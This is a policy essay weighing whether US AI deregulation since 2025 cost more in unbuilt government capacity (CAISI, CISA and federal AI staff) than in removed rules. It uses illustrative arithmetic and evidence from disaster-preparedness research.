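# Government preparedness not built: the long-run cost of deregulatory periods in AI policy

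## What the argument claims

The argument from unbuilt capacity is a criticism of US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had set federal AI policy under President Biden. Its proponents think the main harm was to institutional preparedness, or capacity, which is the staff, information, legal authority and plans that let a government understand a danger and act on it when it comes. The government lost some existing capacity, but they think it failed to build even more than it lost. Many other critics object to the loss of direct oversight, meaning rules and checks that bind AI developers now, such as required tests or approvals, but proponents of this argument think the oversight lost in 2025 was slight.

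Proponents seldom lay the argument out step by step, but it has roughly this form:

1. In January 2025 little binding federal oversight of AI developers existed for anyone to remove.
2. The government was, however, building capacity.
3. Capacity has a lead time (the time from deciding to build it to being able to use it) of years.
4. An AI emergency may come sooner than that.
5. So the larger loss is the capacity that the government did not build.

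### Dates and names

Five dates are enough to follow the dispute.

- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Congress had passed no AI law, so the order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for commandeering industry in an emergency. According to *Neuron Makers*, an online history of the field, any company training a model above a certain size had to notify the government and hand over the results of its red-teaming, the tests in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do.
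- January 2025: President Trump revokes that order, calling the old policy an obstacle to American leadership in AI.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which relies on private companies for progress. Among its first items, as Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* records, was a review of existing policies that might hinder AI.
- June 2026: A new executive order asks developers to submit unreleased frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) for government assessment. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the first federal review framework for such models. It is voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers.
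- September 2026: AI companies and President Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, and Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the instruction to agencies to adopt it.

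The office at the centre of the argument has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most of the debate predates the last change and uses CAISI.

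### How much support the premises have

The easiest premise to support is that there was little oversight to remove. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the vast majority of safety efforts as voluntary and industry-led. The reporting duty in the 2023 order is the obvious exception, but it is hard to classify. It counts as oversight because it bound developers, though it only required them to inform the government, and a company could report alarming results and release the model anyway. It also counts as government capacity because it gave the government information. Its lapse can therefore be counted as a loss of either oversight or capacity, and anyone who wants to show that one loss was larger than the other has to decide which.

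There is decent evidence that the government had begun building preparedness. The AI Safety Institute signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In early 2025, a personnel memo seemed to put newly hired federal workers at risk. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* pointed out at the time that this included nearly the whole institute, because virtually all of its staff were still on probation. An office with so many new staff was clearly growing, but it is much harder to say how large or how good it would have become.

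Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) make the fullest case for long lead times in *The Next Mythos Moments*. Both are fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, and Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, so the paper is partly a defence of a former employer's approach. They start with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. They argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because companies in control of important software could use a private version to find and patch their own flaws, and a few weeks' head start might have been all they needed. A model that helped people make biological weapons would be a harder case, because vaccines, pathogen surveillance, screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and stockpiles of protective equipment all take far longer than a few weeks. They think the same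 of testing standards, which officials cannot improvise once a crisis has started. The argument is persuasive about vaccines but closer to an assertion about testing teams, because they don't estimate how long a team takes to assemble, and the argument depends on it.

In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) argues that AI is developing so fast that an emergency could come before the government is prepared. Anthropic had said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its code, up from low single digits a year earlier, and some researchers thought it plausible that three years of progress might soon fit into one. If so, a year's delay in hiring would set the government back further each year. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that some shocks would have nothing to do with a new model, such as a conflict over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips.

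Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. It also depends on the claim that, under a different policy, the government would have gone on building and officials would have used what they built. Proponents tend to take this for granted.

### Four kinds of capacity

Pahlka (2024) defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals, which covers everything from passports to bridges. In the AI debate, people usually use "capacity" to mean one of four things.

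Technical staff are people who can examine a model themselves rather than take the developer's word for it. An example is a CAISI evaluator who checks whether a new model can break into a water company's control system.

A reporting channel is a standing way for developers or others to tell the government about models, tests or incidents, whether reporting is required or voluntary. One example is a secure address to which an engineer at an AI company can send a worrying test result without risking dismissal. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for raising regulatory capacity without much burden on developers, includes both the secure channel and protection for people who use it.

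A legal authority is a power in law to require, inspect, restrict or spend. A statute that let CAISI demand access to a model before its release would grant one. CAISI has no such statute, or even one establishing it, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

An emergency power is a legal authority that officials can use at once in a crisis, outside ordinary procedure. An example would be a power to suspend a model for three days while evaluators examine it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), written after Anthropic's two models had been offline for 18 days, objects that officials have no power this limited.

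Having one of these without the others can make matters worse. Bailey worries about power without expertise, because officials who cannot measure risk cannot tell a dangerous new ability from an old flaw in a stronger model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about power without a reporting duty. A developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model may well keep quiet if no rule requires it to tell anyone and its executives have just watched the government shut down a competitor.

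### Structural and substantive deregulation

The most useful distinction for this debate comes from *Structural Deregulation*, a 2021 article by the law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, which was not about AI. It separates two things a president can do to an agency. Substantive deregulation weakens or repeals particular rules or policies, such as a pollution limit or a labour standard. Structural deregulation weakens the agency's ability to do its job, through its staff, leadership, budget, expertise or reputation. Freeman and Jacobs thought structural deregulation was worse in three respects.

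A loss of government capacity is harder to see than the repeal of a rule. An agency that repeals a rule must normally do so in public and invite comment, but it doesn't have to announce that a post has stayed vacant for a year or that an office now spends its days on busywork. Each of these changes looks minor, and their combined effect becomes clear only over time.

It is also harder to challenge in court. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make rules, exempts agency management and personnel matters from its rulemaking requirements, and courts generally treat the president as outside the act altogether. The Constitution obliges the president to execute the laws faithfully, but courts may have no remedy when a president fails to. Other statutes protect civil servants and agency budgets, but presidents have found ways around them. In *President Trump’s Campaign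 of ‘Structural Deregulation’*, Freeman and Jacobs (2025) conceded that their earlier view of legal challenges had perhaps been too pessimistic, since judges had already blocked several of the new administration's measures. But they argued that the damage may be done before the courts act.

Dismantling an agency is also harder to reverse than repealing a rule. The next president can restore a rule by much the same procedure that removed it, but restoring an agency means finding people again, and the departed staff took the institutional memory with them. Rebuilding takes time that the new president would otherwise spend governing.

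Their cases, however, are existing agencies that a president then weakened. In early 2025 the administration reportedly planned to keep about 290 of the 10,000 employees of the US Agency for International Development. It ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop all work. The harm in such cases can be measured against the job Congress gave the agency, which the agency can no longer do.

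The AI argument is partly about agencies that nobody had built. Congress had given the AI Safety Institute no statutory job to undermine, and there was no earlier, larger institute to compare it with. That makes the loss even harder to see than the ones Freeman and Jacobs describe, but also easier to exaggerate, because a critic can imagine the missing institution to be as large and competent as the argument requires. The revocation of the 2023 order also doesn't fit neatly into either category. President Trump revoked it openly, and a later president could reissue the text, which resembles ordinary substantive deregulation. But the revocation also ended a source of information for the government, and reissuing the order would not recover what went uncollected in the meantime.

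### Who argues what

The argument has two versions, which need different evidence. In an October 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, former Department of Homeland Security official Mary Ellen Callahan called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. "Weakening" and "rebuilding" both imply that the capacity once existed, so her version needs evidence that it has declined. Bailey, writing in July, said that the country has no reliable way to measure frontier risk, no agreed process for acting on it, and no institution built for either. That version needs some reason to think that the institution would otherwise have been built.

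*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a June 2026 essay in Just Security, ties the loss to particular events. It argues that when the administration revoked the 2023 order, it threw away tools, including the collection of red-team results, that were designed to reveal the kind of risk it was scrambling to handle seventeen months later. The essay has the sequence right, but it is less clear whether the tools would have helped, because the government did hear about the danger in this case. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, and companies with early access warned of what it could do.

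Some people reply that nothing useful was lost. The investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have dismissed most such risks as hypotheticals spread by "doomers", although Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that Sacks conceded the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". *AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accused the old institute of leaning towards regulation and said it risked missing the crucial threats. The America First Policy Institute, which is friendly to the administration, praises the repeal of Biden-era rules but also says that the government has been dangerously behind on AI for years, without the staff, mandate or technical capacity to see obvious trends coming. It therefore accepts that capacity matters, but holds that the government already lacked it before 2025.

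Others say that the work continued under new names. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (June 2025), MacKenzie welcomed what he called the continuation of the institute's core mission. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main contact for testing. Carvao (2025) disagreed, seeing the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Names are poor evidence either way, because an office can keep its mission on paper but lose the people who carried it out, or drop "safety" from its title and keep running the same tests. Settling this disagreement requires evidence about staff, funding and published work.

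A last group agrees that little binding oversight existed but draws the opposite lesson, that the country lacks binding rules and that more experts in an office without power would not supply them. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, wants Congress to legislate and, if it will not, sees a political opening and even a moral duty for the states to act. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because legal authority is itself a kind of capacity, but the two sides differ on what to do first. In September 2026 Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged consensus on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable that year. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are similarly pessimistic and conclude that the executive branch should build what it can without waiting for Congress. The problem with that plan, as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* shows, is that the executive branch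 also built the 2023 order without Congress, and the next president rescinded it in his first week.

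## When unbuilt capacity costs more than removed rules

A rule is easier to restore than an agency, as Freeman and Jacobs argued, but slower recovery alone doesn't make a loss larger. Simple arithmetic shows what else must be true for the loss from unbuilt capacity to exceed the loss from removed rules.

### A stock and a switch

Capacity grows slowly while a government invests in it and decays once the government stops, because staff leave, contacts move on and tests fall behind newer models. If a fifth of an office's remaining staff left each year and nobody replaced them, about half would be gone after three years. Restoring a removed rule can also be difficult, since agencies normally have to consult before they make a rule, and *Radical Optionality* warns that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. But once restored, the rule can apply in full from its first day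 and has roughly the same effect as before.

Suppose a government removes a rule and stops building capacity at the same time. The expected loss from the unbuilt capacity is roughly

(yearly chance of an emergency) × (years of delay in readiness) × (extra damage when unready)

and the loss from the removed rule is

(yearly harm from the missing rule) × (years until the rule returns).

Take some invented numbers. The chance of an emergency is 5 percent a year, readiness comes three years late, and an emergency does 100 units more damage to an unready country than to a ready one. The capacity loss is then 5% × 3 × 100 = 15. If the missing rule does 4 units of harm a year and returns after two and a half years, that loss is 4 × 2.5 = 10. On these figures the unbuilt capacity costs half as much again as the rule. (Readiness is delayed for longer than the rule is gone because the next government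 has to replace what decayed before it can build any further.)

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If the yearly chance of an emergency is 2 percent, the capacity loss is 6. If the chance is still 5 percent but improvisation recovers 70 percent of the benefit of being ready, the loss is 4.5. The two losses are equal at a yearly chance of about 3.3 percent, or when improvisation recovers a third of the benefit. Anyone who thinks the capacity loss was larger is therefore making assumptions, stated or not, about how likely an emergency is and how well officials improvise.

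Even if the chance of an emergency were 5 percent a year, three years would pass without one about six times in seven. A few quiet years would therefore be poor evidence that nobody needed the capacity.

The harm from a delay depends on when it falls as well as how long it lasts. Suppose an office that would have been ready in 2030 will now be ready in 2033. The delay does harm only if the emergency comes between those dates. If it comes in 2027, the office is unready under either policy. Proponents stress both that capacity takes years to build and that an emergency may come soon, but if building takes long enough and the emergency comes soon enough, the lost years hardly matter. A half-built office may be of some use, however, and a government that loses existing capacity is less prepared immediately. The timing problem is therefore worse for critics who regret that an institution was never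 built than for those who say existing expertise has declined.

### Doing without the probabilities

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing AI policy on calculations like this one, which multiply probabilities by damage. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from many past accidents, and poker players can work out odds from a precise model of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither a useful class of past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and sometimes it isn't clear whether the policy would raise or lower the risk.

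The formula can't settle whether unbuilt capacity costs more than removed rules. If estimates of the yearly chance ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, the capacity loss would fall anywhere between 1.5 and 15. But the formula can still show which disagreements matter, even without a reliable estimate of that chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They see AI as a technology like earlier ones, whose effects depend on how people and organisations adopt it. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss, because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Yet they centre policy on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Much of what they list is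 capacity, though they don't call it that, including technical expertise in government and early-warning systems. They call these "no regret" policies because they are worth having whatever AI turns out to be.

People can therefore doubt that there is an emergency and still want the government to build capacity. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise that AI is normal technology but allows that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. It argues that if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down defences while adversaries speed up attacks. When people with opposite forecasts can accept the same policy, that is some evidence that the policy is robust.

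Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports building capacity, but it is not evidence that the capacity mattered more than the rules. Its no-regret list also includes direct oversight, in the form of transparency requirements for developers and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning licences and bans that limit who may build or release powerful models. Their essay therefore gives little support to the view that the light rules were dispensable.

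The America First Policy Institute makes a deregulatory case for government preparedness. Its main example is the shortage of electricity for AI. It argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing could have foreseen the shortage years ahead, which would have let the government start removing obstacles to new supply sooner. It asks Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. By its count, CAISI had received $30 million in total since its founding, compared with more than $330 million for its British counterpart.

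If the institute is right, the formula understates the loss from unbuilt capacity because it leaves out what experts do in ordinary years, such as buying software sensibly or spotting outdated rules. An everyday benefit of 1 unit a year, also an invented figure, would add 3 to the loss. In the case with a 2 percent chance, the loss would rise from 6 to 9, still below the 10 on the other side. The same hire also won't always be useful both day to day and in an emergency. An analyst who can forecast electricity demand, for example, may be of little help when someone uses a model to attack a hospital network.

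### Objections to the comparison

Some measures are both rules and ways of building government capacity, such as the reporting duty in the 2023 order. Such a duty gives officials practice as well as information. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, argues that officials who start collecting early learn to store, analyse and share sensitive material, while those who start in a crisis make worse decisions and protect companies' secrets less well. It estimates the total burden of the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule at about five companies each sending one email every few months. If that is right, dropping the rule saved the industry almost nothing, and a critic can fairly count both the lost rule and the lost capacity against the decision.

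*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would start with voluntary sharing and move to mandatory reporting and testing if needed. It expects voluntary sharing to prove inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness, and recommends that officials draft a plan for the mandatory requirements now. The plan is a cheap form of government capacity, meant to let officials impose the requirements faster.

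Capacity built early can go out of date. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. Winter and Bullock cite this case to argue for definitions that an agency can update. But the case is about a rule, and staff stay useful longer than thresholds because they can learn about new kinds of model. Obsolescence is a more serious worry for capacity aimed at a single threat, such as a stockpile or a set of tests for one type of weapon.

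Industry may also capture government capacity. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to be a "front door" through which companies ask the government for help, including help with deregulation, while the same office tests their models for dangerous abilities. It also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector careers. The proposal is understandable because federal pay tops out at about $250,000, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000 by the institute's figures. But a part-time evaluator whose main employer builds the models, or competes with the company that does, has a conflict of interest that a full-time official would not. Captured capacity still counts as staff and budget, so a head count would overstate the protection it gives.

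Government capacity can also be misused. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of how well the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to AI threats, suggested working out what officials would need to halt a dangerous system quickly, such as the locations of major data centres and the ability to shut one down. A president who wanted to punish a company could use the same information and power. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. They think skill at testing models is quite unlikely to do similar harm, which seems right. The risk lies mostly in emergency powers and much less in technical staff, so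 an argument for "capacity" in general would also support the powers most open to misuse.

The government may not need its own expertise. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models, and AI tools may soon do part of an evaluator's work, which would shorten the time a new team needs. In the invented example, such substitutes would have to recover only a third of the benefit of readiness to reduce the capacity loss to the level of the loss from removed rules. Winter and Bullock reply that even the leading proposals for private governance depend on a competent government office to license and supervise the private bodies, and that an industry group can't force an unwilling company to follow its standards. Their reply is convincing for legal authority but weaker for technical staff, because a private laboratory under contract might be able to do most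 of the technical work.

Building more capacity does not create the political will to use it. If there is only an even chance that officials would act on what their experts told them, the expected value of the capacity halves, and the loss from not having it falls from 15 to 7.5. Rules are less vulnerable to this problem. A government can fail to enforce a rule, but companies that obey it do so without waiting for a decision during a crisis.

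### Whether deregulation causes the loss

Only the part of the delay that a different policy would have avoided should count against the policy that caused it, but so far all of it has been counted. Deregulation and lost capacity also don't always go together. According to Brookings' *Assessing the State of AI Adoption Across the Federal Government*, President Trump revoked the 2023 order but kept many of the structures that had developed under it, including agencies' chief AI officers and inventories of how the government uses AI. These exist mainly to help agencies adopt AI and would be of limited use in an emergency. Structural deregulation can do the reverse, reducing an agency's capacity while leaving its rules in force. The US thrift examiners of the 1980s are an especially useful case because their capacity fell for a reason unconnected with the danger, and such cases are hard to find.

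The best evidence that governments neglect preparedness whoever is in power comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared how US counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings in each election, so the results rest on changes in spending within a county over time.

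A county where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a head gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit is unlikely to be the main reason.

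Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, yet preparedness was by far the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 over its lifetime. These are averages, and an extra dollar would probably prevent less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. The lifetime figure also assumes that preparedness loses 6 percent of its value a year, a rate they took from research on manufacturing equipment. That rate may suit a levee, but a team of specialists whom AI companies are trying to hire could lose value much faster. By the same method, a rate of 20 percent would cut the $15 to about $5.

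The neglect had little to do with party. Excluding firefighting grants, federal preparedness spending never exceeded $1.59 per person in any three-year period studied, under Reagan, Clinton or either Bush. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the New Orleans levees and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date was pushed back to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. Katrina increased public support for preparedness, but only for a while. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their first priority.

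Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) question whether voters are the problem. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results and never asked people what they wanted. Their own national surveys, in 2021 and 2023, found large majorities for more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Ballot measures on prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters may not hear about this spending because it makes no news. If so, a president who publicised preparedness might gain from it, though as things stand a president still gets no votes for it. An AI testing office would probably earn a president less credit than a levee, because people can see a levee.

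Kapoor and Narayanan offer a further explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They think decades of accumulated veto points have left the federal government bad at passing legislation, providing money and getting many agencies to cooperate, all of which resilience needs. Even measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action. They expect a government in this position to fall back on drastic action that the president can take without anyone's agreement. If they are right, the formula omits one harm of unbuilt capacity, which is the damage an unprepared government may itself do when it finally acts.

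Governments of both parties build too little preparedness, but that doesn't excuse any particular administration, and some have also cut what others built. Healy and Malhotra describe Project Impact, a programme of grants for local disaster preparedness that the Clinton administration began in the late 1990s. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage from that earthquake.

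If ordinary neglect would have caused one of the three years of delay under any president, deregulation caused only two. The capacity loss is then 5% × 2 × 100 = 10, equal to the loss from the missing rule. The case against the 2025 policy therefore depends on how much faster another government would have built that capacity.

### Four questions for each case

Banking crises and pandemics can show whether unbuilt capacity cost more than removed rules in other fields, though they can't provide the missing numbers for AI. Asking the same four questions about each case makes them comparable.

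1. How long was the lead time? The count should run from the decision to build to the first day of real use, and should include how much already existed. If officials could build the thing in weeks, a few years of neglect did little harm.

2. Could improvisation substitute? Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme of 2020, is the usual example of success. What matters is how much of the benefit officials recovered, and how much damage occurred while they were still improvising.

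3. Was the capacity fit for the threat? After the attacks of September 2001, federal money moved towards terrorism. Preparedness spending rose overall, but outside the firefighting grants it fell to 53 cents a head in the three years before the 2004 election, the lowest figure in Healy and Malhotra's data. Katrina struck the following year.

4. Did officials use it? An examiner's warning that a superior ignored, or a pandemic plan that nobody opened, is a failure of a different kind, and more staff would not have prevented it.

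## Technical staff and budgets: what the United States lost, kept and rebuilt

### AI specialists

The 2023 executive order started a hiring drive, the National AI Talent Surge, to bring AI specialists into federal agencies. By October 2024 the White House had counted 250 hires, and the task force in charge planned to add more than 500 by September 2025, according to Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025). Such people had been rare in government. The share of federal technical job listings that asked for AI skills rose from zero in 2016 to about 9 percent in 2024, but that was only 318 posts, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026).

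Several former officials told Bennett, in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that most of the 250 had left government by the spring of 2025. One of them, the recruiter Angelica Quirarte, estimated that about 10 percent remained. She was well placed to know because she had helped hire the group, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration.

The surge's hires were easy to dismiss because they were new. Federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when an agency can remove them with little of the process that protects established staff. In February 2025, many of the hires were still on probation, and others held fixed-term posts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, dismissed thousands of probationary and fixed-term employees. More AI specialists lost their jobs when DOGE took over the US Digital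 Service and closed 18F, an office that built online services for other agencies.

Nobody seems to have singled out the staff who left because they worked on AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people who had designed and deployed AI systems, which was broadly the experience of those who had just left. The loss therefore doesn't follow from the revocation of the 2023 order. Keeping the order would not have prevented most of the losses if DOGE had still dismissed probationary staff, and without DOGE the government could have kept these people even after revoking the order.

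It is also unclear how much their departure reduced preparedness. Bennett describes specialists who worked on shortening waits at Social Security, simplifying tax filing and improving the tracking of veterans' medical care. People with those skills might well be useful in an emergency, but little of this work resembles testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The AI Safety Institute, the office that did test models, fared better than many expected. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the institute's parent agency, and Frazier expected the dismissals to hollow out the institute. The administration did not carry out the plan in full, and the institute kept enough technical staff to continue testing.

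### General technology staff

A total of 19,519 federal employees in technology, data and telecommunications jobs left the government between 20 January and 31 December 2025, according to personnel data in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Agencies hired about 2,300 people for the same kinds of job, so the net loss was 17,228. The net figure is the better one to use because some people leave every year under any president.

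Only about 450 of them were laid off. The rest retired, resigned or left in other ways, many under an offer that paid employees to resign later in the year. The administration stresses that most departures were voluntary, but many of those who left disagree because they had faced the threat of a layoff if they stayed. This dispute hardly matters for preparedness, because the departures leave posts vacant either way. Voluntary departures can do further harm, though, because people who can easily find other work are the most likely to accept such an offer, and they may be the ones an agency would most like to keep.

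Technology workers were a small part of a general reduction in federal staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that the workforce of 22 major agencies fell by more than 11 percent between December 2024 and January 2026.

The losses stalled the overhaul of a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis, and slowed the modernisation of tax systems. The government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, replied that there had been no major disruptions. That appeared to be true in early 2026, but it did not show how the government would handle future events, which are what preparedness is mostly for.

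Critics should not count these 17,228 people among the AI losses, because they were not AI experts. Someone who maintains a benefits database can't evaluate a frontier model. The whole talent surge was equal to about 1.5 percent of that number. The connection to AI is indirect, because an agency with fewer people to patch its software is an easier target for an attacker who uses AI to find flaws.

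The administration is hiring again through the US Tech Force, which launched in late 2025 to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists and drew 6,000 applications within a few months. Companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir lend employees for limited terms and hold their jobs open. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reported that when a congressman asked how this hiring fitted with the earlier dismissals, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, called them "separate issues". Even if the Tech Force meets its target, it will replace about 6 percent of the net loss, and with less experienced people. Brookings adds that permanent staff who dislike a change can wait for a fixed-term colleague to leave.

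### The civilian cybersecurity agency

The clearest loss of existing capacity was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps utilities, hospitals and banks protect theirs. Its staff fell from roughly 3,300 to about 2,200, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026). This loss is not visible in the total for its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, whose workforce shrank by only about 1 percent in GAO's figures.

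The agency lost people at every level. Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that they included members of its red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Stern also left. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, calls him the driving force behind the agency's ransomware warnings. If a programme depends that much on one person, a count of posts is a poor measure of what the agency lost.

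The cuts at CISA were part of the general reduction and had little to do with AI policy. The agency also had political enemies. President Trump dismissed its first director in 2020 for rejecting his claims about that year's election, and Republicans later accused the agency of censoring conservatives when it reported misinformation to social media companies.

Rebuilding has been slow. In March 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced a plan to hire more than 300 people. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that rebuilding would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. He has said the agency needs to hire roughly 600 people. In September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta,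 2026). If the agency hired all 600 and lost nobody else, it would have about 2,800 staff, still 500 fewer than before. The president's budget request for 2027 proposed eliminating about 870 CISA posts, but a House committee advanced a bill with $400 million more than the request.

No one knows how much worse CISA now does its job. In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to find out, acknowledging in their letter that little was known about the effect on the agency's services (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). During the war with Iran, CISA was still working with the FBI to help utilities in at least 12 states deal with cyberattacks. It may have done so more slowly than a fully staffed agency would have, but nobody has shown that.

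President Trump's June 2026 order gave CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency a new joint responsibility, a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Brennan Center objected that the order did not specify how they would staff this work. The Treasury is relatively new to AI, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. CAISI, the office that already had model testers, was not one of the three.

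### CAISI

CAISI kept its budget and much of its technical staff, but it lost two directors within three months and then lost its freedom to publish.

In mid-2026, CAISI was still testing and researching frontier models, as it had under President Biden, according to two people familiar with the office who spoke to Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Many people thought it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its best-known member was Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, who led its work on AI safety.

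Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The loan was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, bringing the total to about $15 million a year. The think tank IFP points out that the loan predated the office's change of name in June 2025 and had a narrower purpose, chiefly to help agencies evaluate AI and adopt it safely.

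The leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, and Burns was out after four days. *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, from MeriTalk, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed when it learned of Burns's past work for Anthropic. Sources told the Daily Signal that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The first account fits the administration's quarrel with Anthropic better, but in both, CAISI's superiors could change its director within a week.

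The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director took over as acting head, and there was still no permanent director in November.

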